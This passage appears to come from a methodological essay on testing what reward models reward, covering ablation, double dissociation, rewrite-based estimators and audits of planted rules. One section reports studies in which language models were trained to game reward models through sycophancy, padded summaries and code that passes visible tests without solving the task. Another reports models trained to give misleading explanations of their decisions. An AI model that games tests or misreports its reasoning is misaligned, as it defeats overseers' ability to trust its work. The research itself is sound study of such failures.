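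This seems right, and it suits reward models well. Neuropsychologists can seldom test the rival explanations, because they can't choose what damage their patients have. A researcher with access to a reward model's weights can test them by varying the strength of an edit, combining edits and repeating them on new texts.

### The design for a reward model

The experiment needs two interventions and two sets of preference pairs. In one set, the responses within each pair should differ only in correctness, and in the other only in length. The researcher chooses the interventions using separate data, then applies each to both sets and measures the reward differences. If the criteria are separate, one intervention should remove only the reward difference due to correctness, and the other only the difference due to length.

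The table shows what happens when we set units of the toy model, 2h1 + max(h2, h3), to zero.

| Units removed | Reward difference, correctness pair | Reward difference, length pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| h1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 and h3 | 2 | 0 |
| h2 only | 2 | 0.9 |
| h4 (agreement) | 2 | 1 |

Removing h1 eliminates the preference for correctness but leaves the preference for length intact, and removing h2 and h3 together does the reverse. A researcher who removed only one unit at a time would miss this, because removing h2 alone lowers the predicted preference for the longer response only from 73% to 71%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. The backup hides less of the effect if the researcher fixes h2 at its average of 0.5 instead of zero. The long response then gets 0.9 from h3 and the short one gets 0.5 from h2, so the difference falls to 0.4. It is worth trying more than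 one replacement value before concluding that a component doesn't matter.

Neuropsychologists also rely on two assumptions that Davies makes explicit. The first is that healthy brains are all organised alike, which they need to assume because the two patients are different people. Researchers studying reward models don't need this assumption, because they can apply both edits to the same model. The second is that damage removes components without adding new ones. Removing a direction can violate this assumption, as it did when it made the toy model penalise agreement.

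Where the edits take place matters too. Most published edits remove a direction from the last hidden state, just before a linear head. Suppose that correct and incorrect responses differ there on average by a vector of length 1, that long and short ones differ by another, and that the head scores these vectors at 2 points and 1 point. If the vectors are at right angles, removing either direction has no effect on the other preference. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5, the preferences become

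$$\text{length without the correctness direction: } 1 - 2\times 0.5 = 0$$

$$\text{correctness without the length direction: } 2 - 1\times 0.5 = 1.5$$

Removing the correctness direction eliminates both preferences, while removing the length direction leaves most of the preference for correctness. This pattern follows from one angle and two numbers, so despite its resemblance to HM's result, it doesn't show that scoring length requires everything that scoring correctness does. A double dissociation at the head would show that the two properties reach it in nearly perpendicular directions. That would help a developer edit the head, but only interventions in earlier layers can show whether those layers process the properties separately.

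### When the starting scores differ

Differences in difficulty have a precise counterpart in reward models, where the same fall in the reward difference can change the predicted preference a little or a lot, depending on where the difference starts. A fall of 2 lowers the predicted preference from 99.8% to 98.2% if the difference starts at 6, but from 73% to 27% if it starts at 1.

This could easily happen in a real experiment. In Nadaf's tests of Skywork's reward model, the average reward difference was 9.4 for safety pairs and 4.5 for correctness pairs. An edit that lowered both differences by 5 points would leave the average safety pair at 4.4, or a predicted preference of 98.8%. The average correctness pair would fall to −0.5, so the model would prefer the incorrect response. Anyone who counted correct rankings would probably report that the edit damaged only correctness.

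Measuring the lost points directly doesn't always help. For example, an edit that halves every score the model gives only changes the units and is not selective.

| Measure | Pair that starts at 6 | Pair that starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 3 | 0.5 |
| Share of the difference lost | 50% | 50% |
| Fall in predicted preference | 4.5 percentage points | 10.9 percentage points |
| Which response wins | No change | No change |

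The edit mainly affects the first pair when measured by points lost, but the second when measured by predicted preference. The other two measures show no selectivity. Rescaling is a realistic concern because the uncertainty edit by Fein and colleagues greatly shrank one Skywork model's reward differences while barely changing its accuracy.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing correctness pairs and length pairs with similar starting differences, which is easy with thousands of pairs to choose from. Shallice's comparison also helps, because it compares the two interventions on the same pairs. If a correctness pair has a larger reward difference after the second edit than after the first, it also has a larger predicted preference, so both measures put the edits in the same order for any single pair. Averages over many pairs can still disagree, since a few extreme pairs may dominate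 the average reward difference but hardly affect the average preference. Researchers should therefore report both averages.

### What to compare an ablation with

An ablation may impair one ability because of how much it damages the model, regardless of what the researcher removed. Experiments on ordinary language models show how to control for this.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the units that responded most selectively to the sentences. They then removed these units and, for comparison, three random sets of the same size. In ten models, removing the most selective 0.125% of units lowered performance on tests of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared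 with 0.1 for random units. The model Mistral could still complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1% of its units, but repeated the word "fool" after losing the most language-selective 1%.

The random sets rule out the possibility that removing any equal number of units would have had the same effect. But units that respond much more to sentences may also be more active in general, and removing a very active unit disturbs a network more than removing a less active one. A stricter control would match the units by layer and typical activation as well as by number. Performance also fell much more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical than on some tasks that ask whether one text answers or follows from another. This might reflect specialisation, as AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest, or performance on some tasks might be easier to disrupt. The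 same procedure found specialised units for reasoning in only three models, and for understanding other people's thoughts in only four.

Roll and colleagues matched the amount of damage more carefully. In five language models with about a billion parameters each, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero. They then had another language model check the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after damage to attention and 59.4% after damage to MLPs, but the kinds of symptom differed. MLP damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage caused relatively more problems with fluency and the forms of words. This difference remained when they compared only conditions with a similar overall number of symptoms, so one kind of damage being more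 severe can't explain it.

This resembles a double dissociation of degree, since every kind of damage caused every kind of symptom to some extent. The differences were also small, no more than about two percentage points for most individual symptoms. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast returned only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Experiments on reward models of a similar size may also need to damage several layers at once, for the same reason that both h2 and h3 must be removed in the toy model.

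Removing a component that everything depends on can also obscure whether two criteria are separate. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) trained a network to repeat both real and made-up words. Psychologists have proposed that people use two routes to do this, one for words they know and one that works for any string of sounds. When the network's hidden units were removed one at a time, the paper found at most a single dissociation between the routes. Removing unit 49 caused errors on up to 80% of both kinds of word, because the network stopped before it reached the end. This is very little evidence about whether the network has two routes, since both would need to reach the end of the word. To detect such components in a reward model, a researcher could add a third set of pairs that differ in something unrelated, such as politeness. An ablation that also abolishes the preference for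 politeness probably removed something general.

### Overlap between lists of components

An approach that takes less compute is to list the components that matter most for each quality and count how many the lists share. Nadaf did this for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, using attribution to find the top ten components for each. The overlap between two lists is the number of components on both, divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine components have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, and two that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

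| | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two qualities | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Average overlap for each quality | 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Components in common | 9 or 10 of 10 | 6 to 8 of 10 |

Two lists of ten components picked at random from 65 would share one or two, so even ArmoRM's lists have much in common. Nadaf concludes that Skywork's model uses the same circuits for every quality, whereas ArmoRM uses partly different circuits for each.

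This evidence is correlational because the lists come from attribution, and Nadaf found that large contributions did not coincide with large patching effects. ArmoRM's lists are also less reliable than Skywork's because they depend on the same tiny reward differences and averaged head vector as ArmoRM's depths.

Even a reliable overlap would be hard to interpret, because each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and some could serve correctness while others serve length. Davies notes that neuropsychologists face the same difficulty when a patient loses two abilities at once, because one injury can destroy two separate but neighbouring systems. Removing the last MLP from Skywork's model would probably disrupt its preferences for both safety and correctness, but this wouldn't show that they are one criterion.

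Low overlap can also mislead. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that lets a model perform a task when everything outside it is disabled. They studied five language models on ten tasks. Five were formal tasks, which concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five were functional tasks, which concern its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. In human brains, one network handles formal tasks and responds little to functional ones, so they expected the circuits for formal tasks to overlap heavily with each other. These formal circuits had little in common with the functional ones, as predicted, but they also had little in common with one another.

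Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on tasks about using language, and the reverse was also true. The two groups of tasks looked separate in this test, but not when the researchers counted the connections that circuits shared. They suggest that a model may have a broad pool of mechanisms for formal tasks, and that each task needs only some of them.

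The second test would also work for reward models. A researcher could find a circuit that preserves the preference for correctness, disable everything else, and see whether the preference for length remains. If it did, the circuit for correctness would be enough to produce the preference for length too, even if the circuits found for the two preferences shared few components.

### Do sycophancy and length exploit the same weakness?

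*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that two reward-model biases share a mechanism. The researchers trained language models to exploit a reward model's faults for high scores. The exploits were sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long summaries, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. At the same time, the researchers trained a detector to recognise exploits from the reward model's hidden states.

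They mapped these hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Sycophantic and overlong responses fell in "nearly identical regions", while gamed code formed its own cluster nearby. They suggest that the first two exploit similar features of the reward model, perhaps surface signs of helpfulness.

The detectors gave similar results. The table shows how well each separated exploits from genuine responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

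| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

A simpler explanation is that chat answers and summaries are both prose, while programs are not. A map of a language model's hidden states would probably put code in its own cluster whether or not any of the responses were exploits. The detectors must do more than recognise prose, since they separate exploits from genuine responses to the same kind of prompt. But the genuine examples were preferred responses from existing datasets, while the exploits came from a model in training, so a detector could partly rely on signs that a text came from that model. Those signs may be similar in chat and summaries.

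The behaviour of the trained models doesn't match the map either. Training a model only to exploit length raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 41.8%. Training it only to game code raised the rate to 58.7%, although gamed code is further from sycophancy on the map than length exploitation is. What a language model learns from one exploit evidently depends on more than how close the exploits are inside the reward model.

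Beigi and colleagues also used the detectors to change the reward. They multiplied each score by a power of the detector's estimated probability that the response was genuine, then trained new language models on the adjusted scores.

| Detector used in training | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
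| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |

The results for sycophancy and code gaming cross over as Shallice's condition requires. The sycophancy detector reduced sycophancy more than the code detector did, and the code detector reduced code gaming more. For sycophancy and length, the results cross by only 3.7 percentage points and 16 tokens, which fits the idea that those two biases are harder to separate. But the detector is an extra network that discounts suspicious responses after the reward model has scored them. The reward model's own computation doesn't change, so the crossing shows that the detectors are specialised, but not whether the reward model handles the biases in separate places. To test that, Beigi and colleagues would have needed to ablate the shared region and measure the effect on pairs that differ only in sycophancy and pairs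 that differ only in length.

Pairs that test for sycophancy and length need care because the two properties are correlated in ordinary text. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When they asked the models for only a verdict, the verdicts had no reliable relation to length. A researcher who took sycophantic and honest responses directly from such a collection would therefore be varying length as well. If an ablation then affected both the sycophancy pairs and the length pairs, the overlap might come from the texts rather than from a criterion shared within the reward model.

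### Half of the design

No published study of a reward model seems to have shown a double dissociation. Fein and colleagues come closest with their length direction. Removing it from AllenAI's reward model undid most of the penalty for longer correct solutions and barely changed accuracy on solutions of similar length, which is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an edit that eliminates the preference for correct solutions and leaves the effect of length unchanged. Their agreement direction did not show even a single dissociation, because removing it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

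That half may be much harder to obtain. Length is a single quantity, but a reward model might detect a wrong sum, a false date and an invalid proof in different ways. An edit that stopped it from detecting wrong sums might not affect its detection of the other two, and an edit broad enough to stop all three might damage much else. A researcher could start with one kind of error, such as a changed number in a solution, and look in the middle layers for components whose removal eliminates only the preference for the correct solution. Success would separate length from the detection of wrong numbers, but each other kind of error would need its own test.

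## Which property of the text is the model responding to?

If removing a "length" direction eliminates a reward model's preference for long responses, the score depends on that direction, but the model may not be rewarding length itself. Researchers usually find such a direction by comparing long responses with short ones, and the long ones may also contain more detail, sound more confident or use more headings. Fein and colleagues compared two versions of the same correct solution, but they had a language model expand the longer one, which could have added explanation as well as words. Because a criterion is a property of the text, identifying one requires responses that differ only in that property.

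Pairs of texts that differ in only one property are hard to make. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal versions intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. A few properties can be changed almost in isolation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* changes only the final answer of a mathematics solution, from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, and measures how the score moves. But the new answer also contradicts the working, so if the score drops when the answer becomes wrong, the model may be penalising the contradiction rather than the wrong answer. The opposite edit helps to separate the two. If the score rises when a correct answer replaces a wrong one at the end of a faulty derivation, the new contradiction can't be the reason.

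### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues estimate the average effect of an attribute, such as length or sentiment, on the score with everything else held fixed. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect. Because such attributes can't be changed by swapping one number, Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite whole responses, then correct for the unwanted changes it makes. Their method is called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

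The naive estimate of how length affects the score is the average score of the long responses minus that of the short ones, but this is confounded by whatever else differs between the two groups. A better estimate comes from asking GPT-4o to shorten each long response and change nothing else, then subtracting the new score from the old one. But GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies the formatting, so the rewrite differs from the original in more than length.

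RATE adds a second rewrite that reverses the first. A long answer becomes short and then long again, and RATE compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. If Re(y, 1) is a longer rewrite of y and Re(y, 0) a shorter one, the estimates for a long and a short original are

$$\delta_{\text{long}} = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

$$\delta_{\text{short}} = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

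and RATE averages them over all the responses.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for length and 0.5 for the polish GPT-4o gives any text it rewrites. A long original scores 3 and a short one scores 2.

| Original | Its score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3.0 | 2.5 (short) | 3.5 (long) | 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 |
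| Short | 2.0 | 3.5 (long) | 2.5 (short) | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 |

The double-rewrite estimate is right in both rows because both texts in each comparison have been polished. The single-rewrite errors happen to cancel if the collection has equal numbers of long and short originals. They would not cancel if the long originals were already tidy and only the short ones gained from polishing. The two single-rewrite estimates would then be 1.0 and 1.5, which average 1.25.

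Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted properties of a rewritten text don't depend on the direction of the rewrite or on the text GPT-4o started from. If the second rewrite added polish that raised the score by another 0.5 points, the estimates in the table would become 1.5 for the long original and 0.5 for the short one. The second assumption is that these properties add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. If polish added 0.5 points to the score of a short answer but 0.8 to that of a long one, RATE would estimate the effect of length as 1.3.

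### RATE's results

To test RATE where they knew the answer, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, so the true effect should be close to zero. FsfairX, the reward model they used, gave one of the misspelled reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate is 0. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the number of typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero.

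Another test of RATE replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment and estimated the effect of length on its output. The sets of reviews ranged from one in which half of the positive reviews were long to one in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's hardly moved.

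Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three reward models: FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. NCSOFT designed OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. By RATE's estimates, OffsetBias improved on FsfairX's length bias by less than the naive estimates imply, and may have started to penalise complexity.

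They published these estimates as charts, but also listed ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The table shows the effect of length estimated from those scores. The original answers score between 0.08 and 0.14.

| Method | Four short originals | Four long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | | | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
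| Double rewrite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they show how much the choice of method can matter. They also suggest how RATE could underestimate the effect. One short original lists "smaller form factors" among the advantages of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o had lengthened the answer and shortened it again, the item still included an explanation that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. If the second rewrite keeps much of what the first one added, RATE compares a long answer with a medium one. Counting the words at each stage would show whether this happens.

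### Changes that reverse along with the attribute

Rewriting a response twice cancels the effect of an unintended change only if that change stays in the text when the attribute switches back. Reber and colleagues' examples of rewriting chatbot responses for sentiment include both changes that stay and changes that switch back.

In one example, the original response asks the user to clarify what "task rabbit" means. GPT-4o was supposed to make it more positive but answered the user's question instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A second rewrite, meant to be more negative, still answered the question and scored 0.094. RATE compares the two rewrites, which reduces the difference from 0.031 to 0.014 and so removes more than half of the spurious effect. In another example, GPT-4o changed a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide into a list of what it is "unable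 to" provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. Comparing the first rewrite with either the original or the second rewrite gives a sentiment effect of about 0.07 points, although the first rewrite had probably also made a true response false.

The same problem affects a larger study that uses RATE's rewriting procedure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of responses that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness to test four reward models trained on Skywork's data and three chatbots acting as judges. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. But in the paper's example of a longer response, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day, a mention of cortisol and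 phrases like "muscular fortification", which add detail and jargon as well as length. Making the response short again would probably remove all of this, so the 60.1% may describe a preference for some mixture of length, detail and jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge the same pairs, which shows whether people share a criterion. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for lists. People therefore mostly shared the models' strong preference for lists.

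A property can be easy to see in the preferred response and still have no effect on the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one response above another, then tested each explanation by adding the property it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Explainers trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Some of the failed explanations may have been correct, because each response was rewritten only once and the rewrite could have damaged something else. Even so, the result is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it fits the two responses.

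### Checking an edit from the inside

An informal 2024 study used sparse autoencoders to see which properties an edit had changed. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's collection of chatbot conversations. The study examined 2,000 preference pairs with large reward differences, removed features one at a time to find those that affected the score most, and then wrote new texts to test what each feature responded to.

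One feature fired on "I don't know", and removing it raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. When the question was about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored below the correct answer, as expected, but removing the feature closed only part of the gap. Punctuation also influenced the scores. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer raised its score, and removing four related features cancelled this rise for some wordings but not for others. Editing the text showed that the phrase mattered, but the four features did not always fully explain its effect.

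In the discussion that followed, a reader asked whether features were needed, since a developer could read high-scoring responses, guess what they have in common, and test the guess by editing the text. The study's author replied that features can reveal side effects of the edit. For example, someone who shortens a response might delete its final full stop without noticing, and a feature for punctuation would show the change.

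It's also unclear which text edit corresponds to removing a feature. If a feature fires on exclamation marks, the matching edit could replace each mark with a full stop or delete it. The reward model may score the two resulting texts differently.

### Do text edits and internal edits agree?

Few studies have applied both kinds of edit to the same property of a reward model. Sun and colleagues did so for politeness, in an addition to their work on Markdown. Adding polite phrases to dispreferred responses lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, so these phrases affected its scores. When they switched off their chosen features, accuracy on the polite versions was 66.0%. Showing that the two results agree also requires the edited model's accuracy on the original responses. If that were also about 66%, the edit would have removed the effect of politeness. If it were 70.5%, polite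 phrases would still lower accuracy by 4.5 points, and the edit would only have improved accuracy in general.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that rewrites and natural differences between responses can identify different things inside a model. They trained an autoencoder on the final hidden states of five reward models and assigned one of its units to each of seven properties, including length, confidence and sycophancy. During training, each unit had to follow natural differences in its property, such as word count for length. For most properties, the unit also had to move in the right direction when a rewrite increased or decreased the property. A separate unit captured changes common to all rewrites, which serves much the same purpose as RATE's second rewrite.

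They then left out each kind of training in turn.

| Training | Correlation with natural differences | Moves in the right direction after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.55 | 99% |
| Without natural differences | 0.17 | 100% |
| Without rewrites | 0.53 | 75% |

A unit's activation can change in the expected direction on nearly every rewrite for length and still correlate only weakly with length in ordinary responses. This may be because a language model lengthens text in a way that people and other models don't. A direction found only from rewrites may capture that way of lengthening text, while one found from natural text may capture whatever tends to accompany length.

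Liu and colleagues used the units to edit the head vector. For each property, they removed the direction in which hidden states vary with the unit, the kind of pattern Haufe and colleagues recommend for locating a signal. Removing one such direction improved accuracy by 6.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, compared with 0.5 points for the direction the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the unit's contribution. The gain shows that the edit helps on these pairs. To show that it removed the effect of length itself, they would have to lengthen responses and compare how much the scores change with and without the edit.

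The neuron edit by Shinoda and colleagues did not reduce FsfairX's choice of longer responses, and the model's accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was right barely changed, from 77.93% to 78.02%. RATE offers another explanation for this. If Reber and colleagues are right that much of FsfairX's apparent length bias comes from confounding, length may have had little effect for the edit to remove. The two papers used different texts, so checking this explanation would require running both tests on the same responses.

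The most systematic comparison comes from outside reward modelling. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate texts from explicit causal models. In one dataset, a disease determines a patient's symptoms, and GPT-4o writes a forum post describing them. To see how a symptom affects a classifier, they change the symptom, update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the post again with the same fictional author and outline. They then check how often other methods for estimating these effects rank two changes in the same order as this procedure does. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

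On the disease texts, erasing a symptom from the model's activations scored 0.46, and asking a language model to edit the post scored 0.36. The best method, which looked for a similar existing post with the changed symptom, scored 0.75. Neither erasure nor text editing was reliable here, so when they disagree about a reward model, the text edit isn't automatically right. They may disagree partly because they measure different effects. Toker and colleagues let a change affect everything that depends on it, whereas erasure targets a single concept. Matching may also have an advantage because it picks from posts generated in the same way as the reference texts.

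### What each kind of edit adds

A well-controlled text edit can establish that a reward model uses a criterion, even if we don't know how the network computes it. Text edits also avoid the unnatural activations that patching can create, because the network processes each edited response from the beginning.

The best way to avoid mislabelling a criterion is probably to change the property in several ways. To test length, a researcher could repeat sentences, add empty phrases, or add relevant examples. If all three raise the score, length is a good description of what they have in common. If only the examples do, the model is more likely to be rewarding detail. Internal evidence can show whether the three edits affect the score through the same components, which would help predict the effect of an untested way of adding length.

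It also matters to a developer who wants to change the model. In the toy model, making a long response short lowers the score by 1 point. The same edit would have the same effect in a model with a single unit for length and no backup. Text edits can't distinguish the two designs, because both give every response the same score. Removing h2 would distinguish them, because it would eliminate the preference for length in the single-unit design but leave most of it in the toy model.

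## How well do these methods recover a rule that is already known?

We know that removing h2 would tell those two designs apart only because we wrote both formulas. Nobody has a formula for a real reward model, so a researcher who ablates one of its layers can't check the conclusion against the truth. For instance, He and colleagues had a language model grade how selective and well scoped their explanations were, with no correct answers to check the grades against. Other researchers have tried the methods on systems they already understand, such as a computer chip and language models trained to follow a planted rule, and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

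### Removing transistors from a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours, disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, a neuroscientist might be tempted to conclude that the transistor is specific to that game.

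The chip has no transistors specific to one game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and removing one stops a game from starting if the game needs that operation to start. The lesion result is correct, but naming the transistor after the game is a mistake, and the name would poorly predict which other games need it. Similarly, a reward model layer whose removal disrupts only the safety pairs in a test set might not be specific to safety.

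Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to brightness. They also tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

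Jonas and Kording agree that the differences between a brain and a processor call for caution, but the processor should be the easier case, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer modules. A stronger objection is that video games are a bad choice of task because each one uses so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely accept this, and say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. People who study reward models can come close to this by writing pairs of responses that differ in one property.

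The size of the lesion matters as well. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers hit with a hammer and finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but this doesn't explain how the card works. Jonas and Kording would not call that understanding, but a developer who only wants to know what a reward model rewards may be content with less.

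### Planted decision rules

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), is the largest test with planted rules. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Each question gave the values of ten named fields, such as the car's price, colour and horsepower. Each model learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. They kept only the models that followed their tree at least 95% of the time.

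The experiment also varied how the models were trained to explain their decisions. A third learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false reason based on fields outside the tree, and a third had no training in explanation. This matters because a method that examines a model's internals may seem to succeed when asking the model would have worked as well.

A language model acting as an auditor then saw ten randomly chosen questions with the audited model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new questions. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly.

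| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

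The gradient tool and relevance patching were the only internal methods that reliably helped, by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points over seeing the decisions alone. The gradient tool measures how sharply the decision responds to small changes in each field's tokens. Relevance patching is similar to attribution patching but uses a modified backward pass in place of the plain gradient. The logit lens (which uses the model's output layer to turn its intermediate states into words), autoencoder features, and circuit tracing (which maps how features influence one another) made almost no difference. Asking the model to explain itself worked better than any other method when its explanations were truthful.

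Part of the gain may only reflect how badly a language model reasons from ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions without using anything from inside the model. The last score is practically the same as that of relevance patching. However, the program relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

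Attribution looks better if the aim is to identify which fields matter, without their exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which penalises both naming irrelevant fields and missing relevant ones. For models without explanation training, relevance patching scored 78%, the voting program 68% and the auditor with no tool 62%. For trees with four fields, the auditor scored 57% with relevance patching and 34% without it, although its predictions hardly improved. Someone auditing a reward model usually wants to know first which properties count, so I would give these figures more weight than the accuracies.

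Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. In 80 of the car models, they analyzed what explained the variation in the importance each tool assigned to five of the fields. For relevance patching, whether the field was in the planted rule explained 56% of the variation, and which field it was explained 3%. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly detected that a field was present in the question, much as h4 registers agreement in the toy model.

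The main comparison doesn't include ablation or exact patching, so it can't show whether interventions work better than attribution. The auditor also couldn't choose which inputs to test. If it could have changed one field at a time and checked whether the decision flipped, as people who audit reward models normally can, it might not have needed a tool.

### What makes a planted rule easier to find

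Planting a rule can damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 of the Pando car models and found that their scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. (A "model organism" is a model trained to have some behaviour so that researchers can study it.) Training new models on the same 80 rules with DPO, a preference-training method, preserved much more of the original model's ability.

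The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in four measures of the models' condition together explained 25% of the variation in its improvement. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain why the logit lens did poorly in Pando, but this evidence is correlational, and there was no comparable result for gradients. Wang and colleagues trained another set of models to have biases in medical reasoning. Among these, models that kept more of their medical ability revealed more of a planted racial bias, but those that conversed better revealed less of a planted gender bias.

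The difficulty of the rule probably matters more. One of the trees included three fields, but most of its branches led to the same outcome, so the decision depended in practice only on whether the car was used. Every method recovered that rule perfectly. For another tree, which depended on all three of its fields, the average accuracy was 63%. A comparison of methods on planted rules should therefore report how complex the rules are in practice.

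Each test should also be repeated. When Wang and colleagues ran the auditor with relevance patching five times on one model, it wrote a different rule nearly every time, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. A difference of a few percentage points between methods means little unless it is averaged over many models, as in Pando.

### Estimated and exact patching on a planted circuit

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared how well exact patching and estimates of it that need less compute find circuits. They knew the correct circuit in one small network because they had trained the network to use that circuit to choose the correct name when completing sentences about two people.

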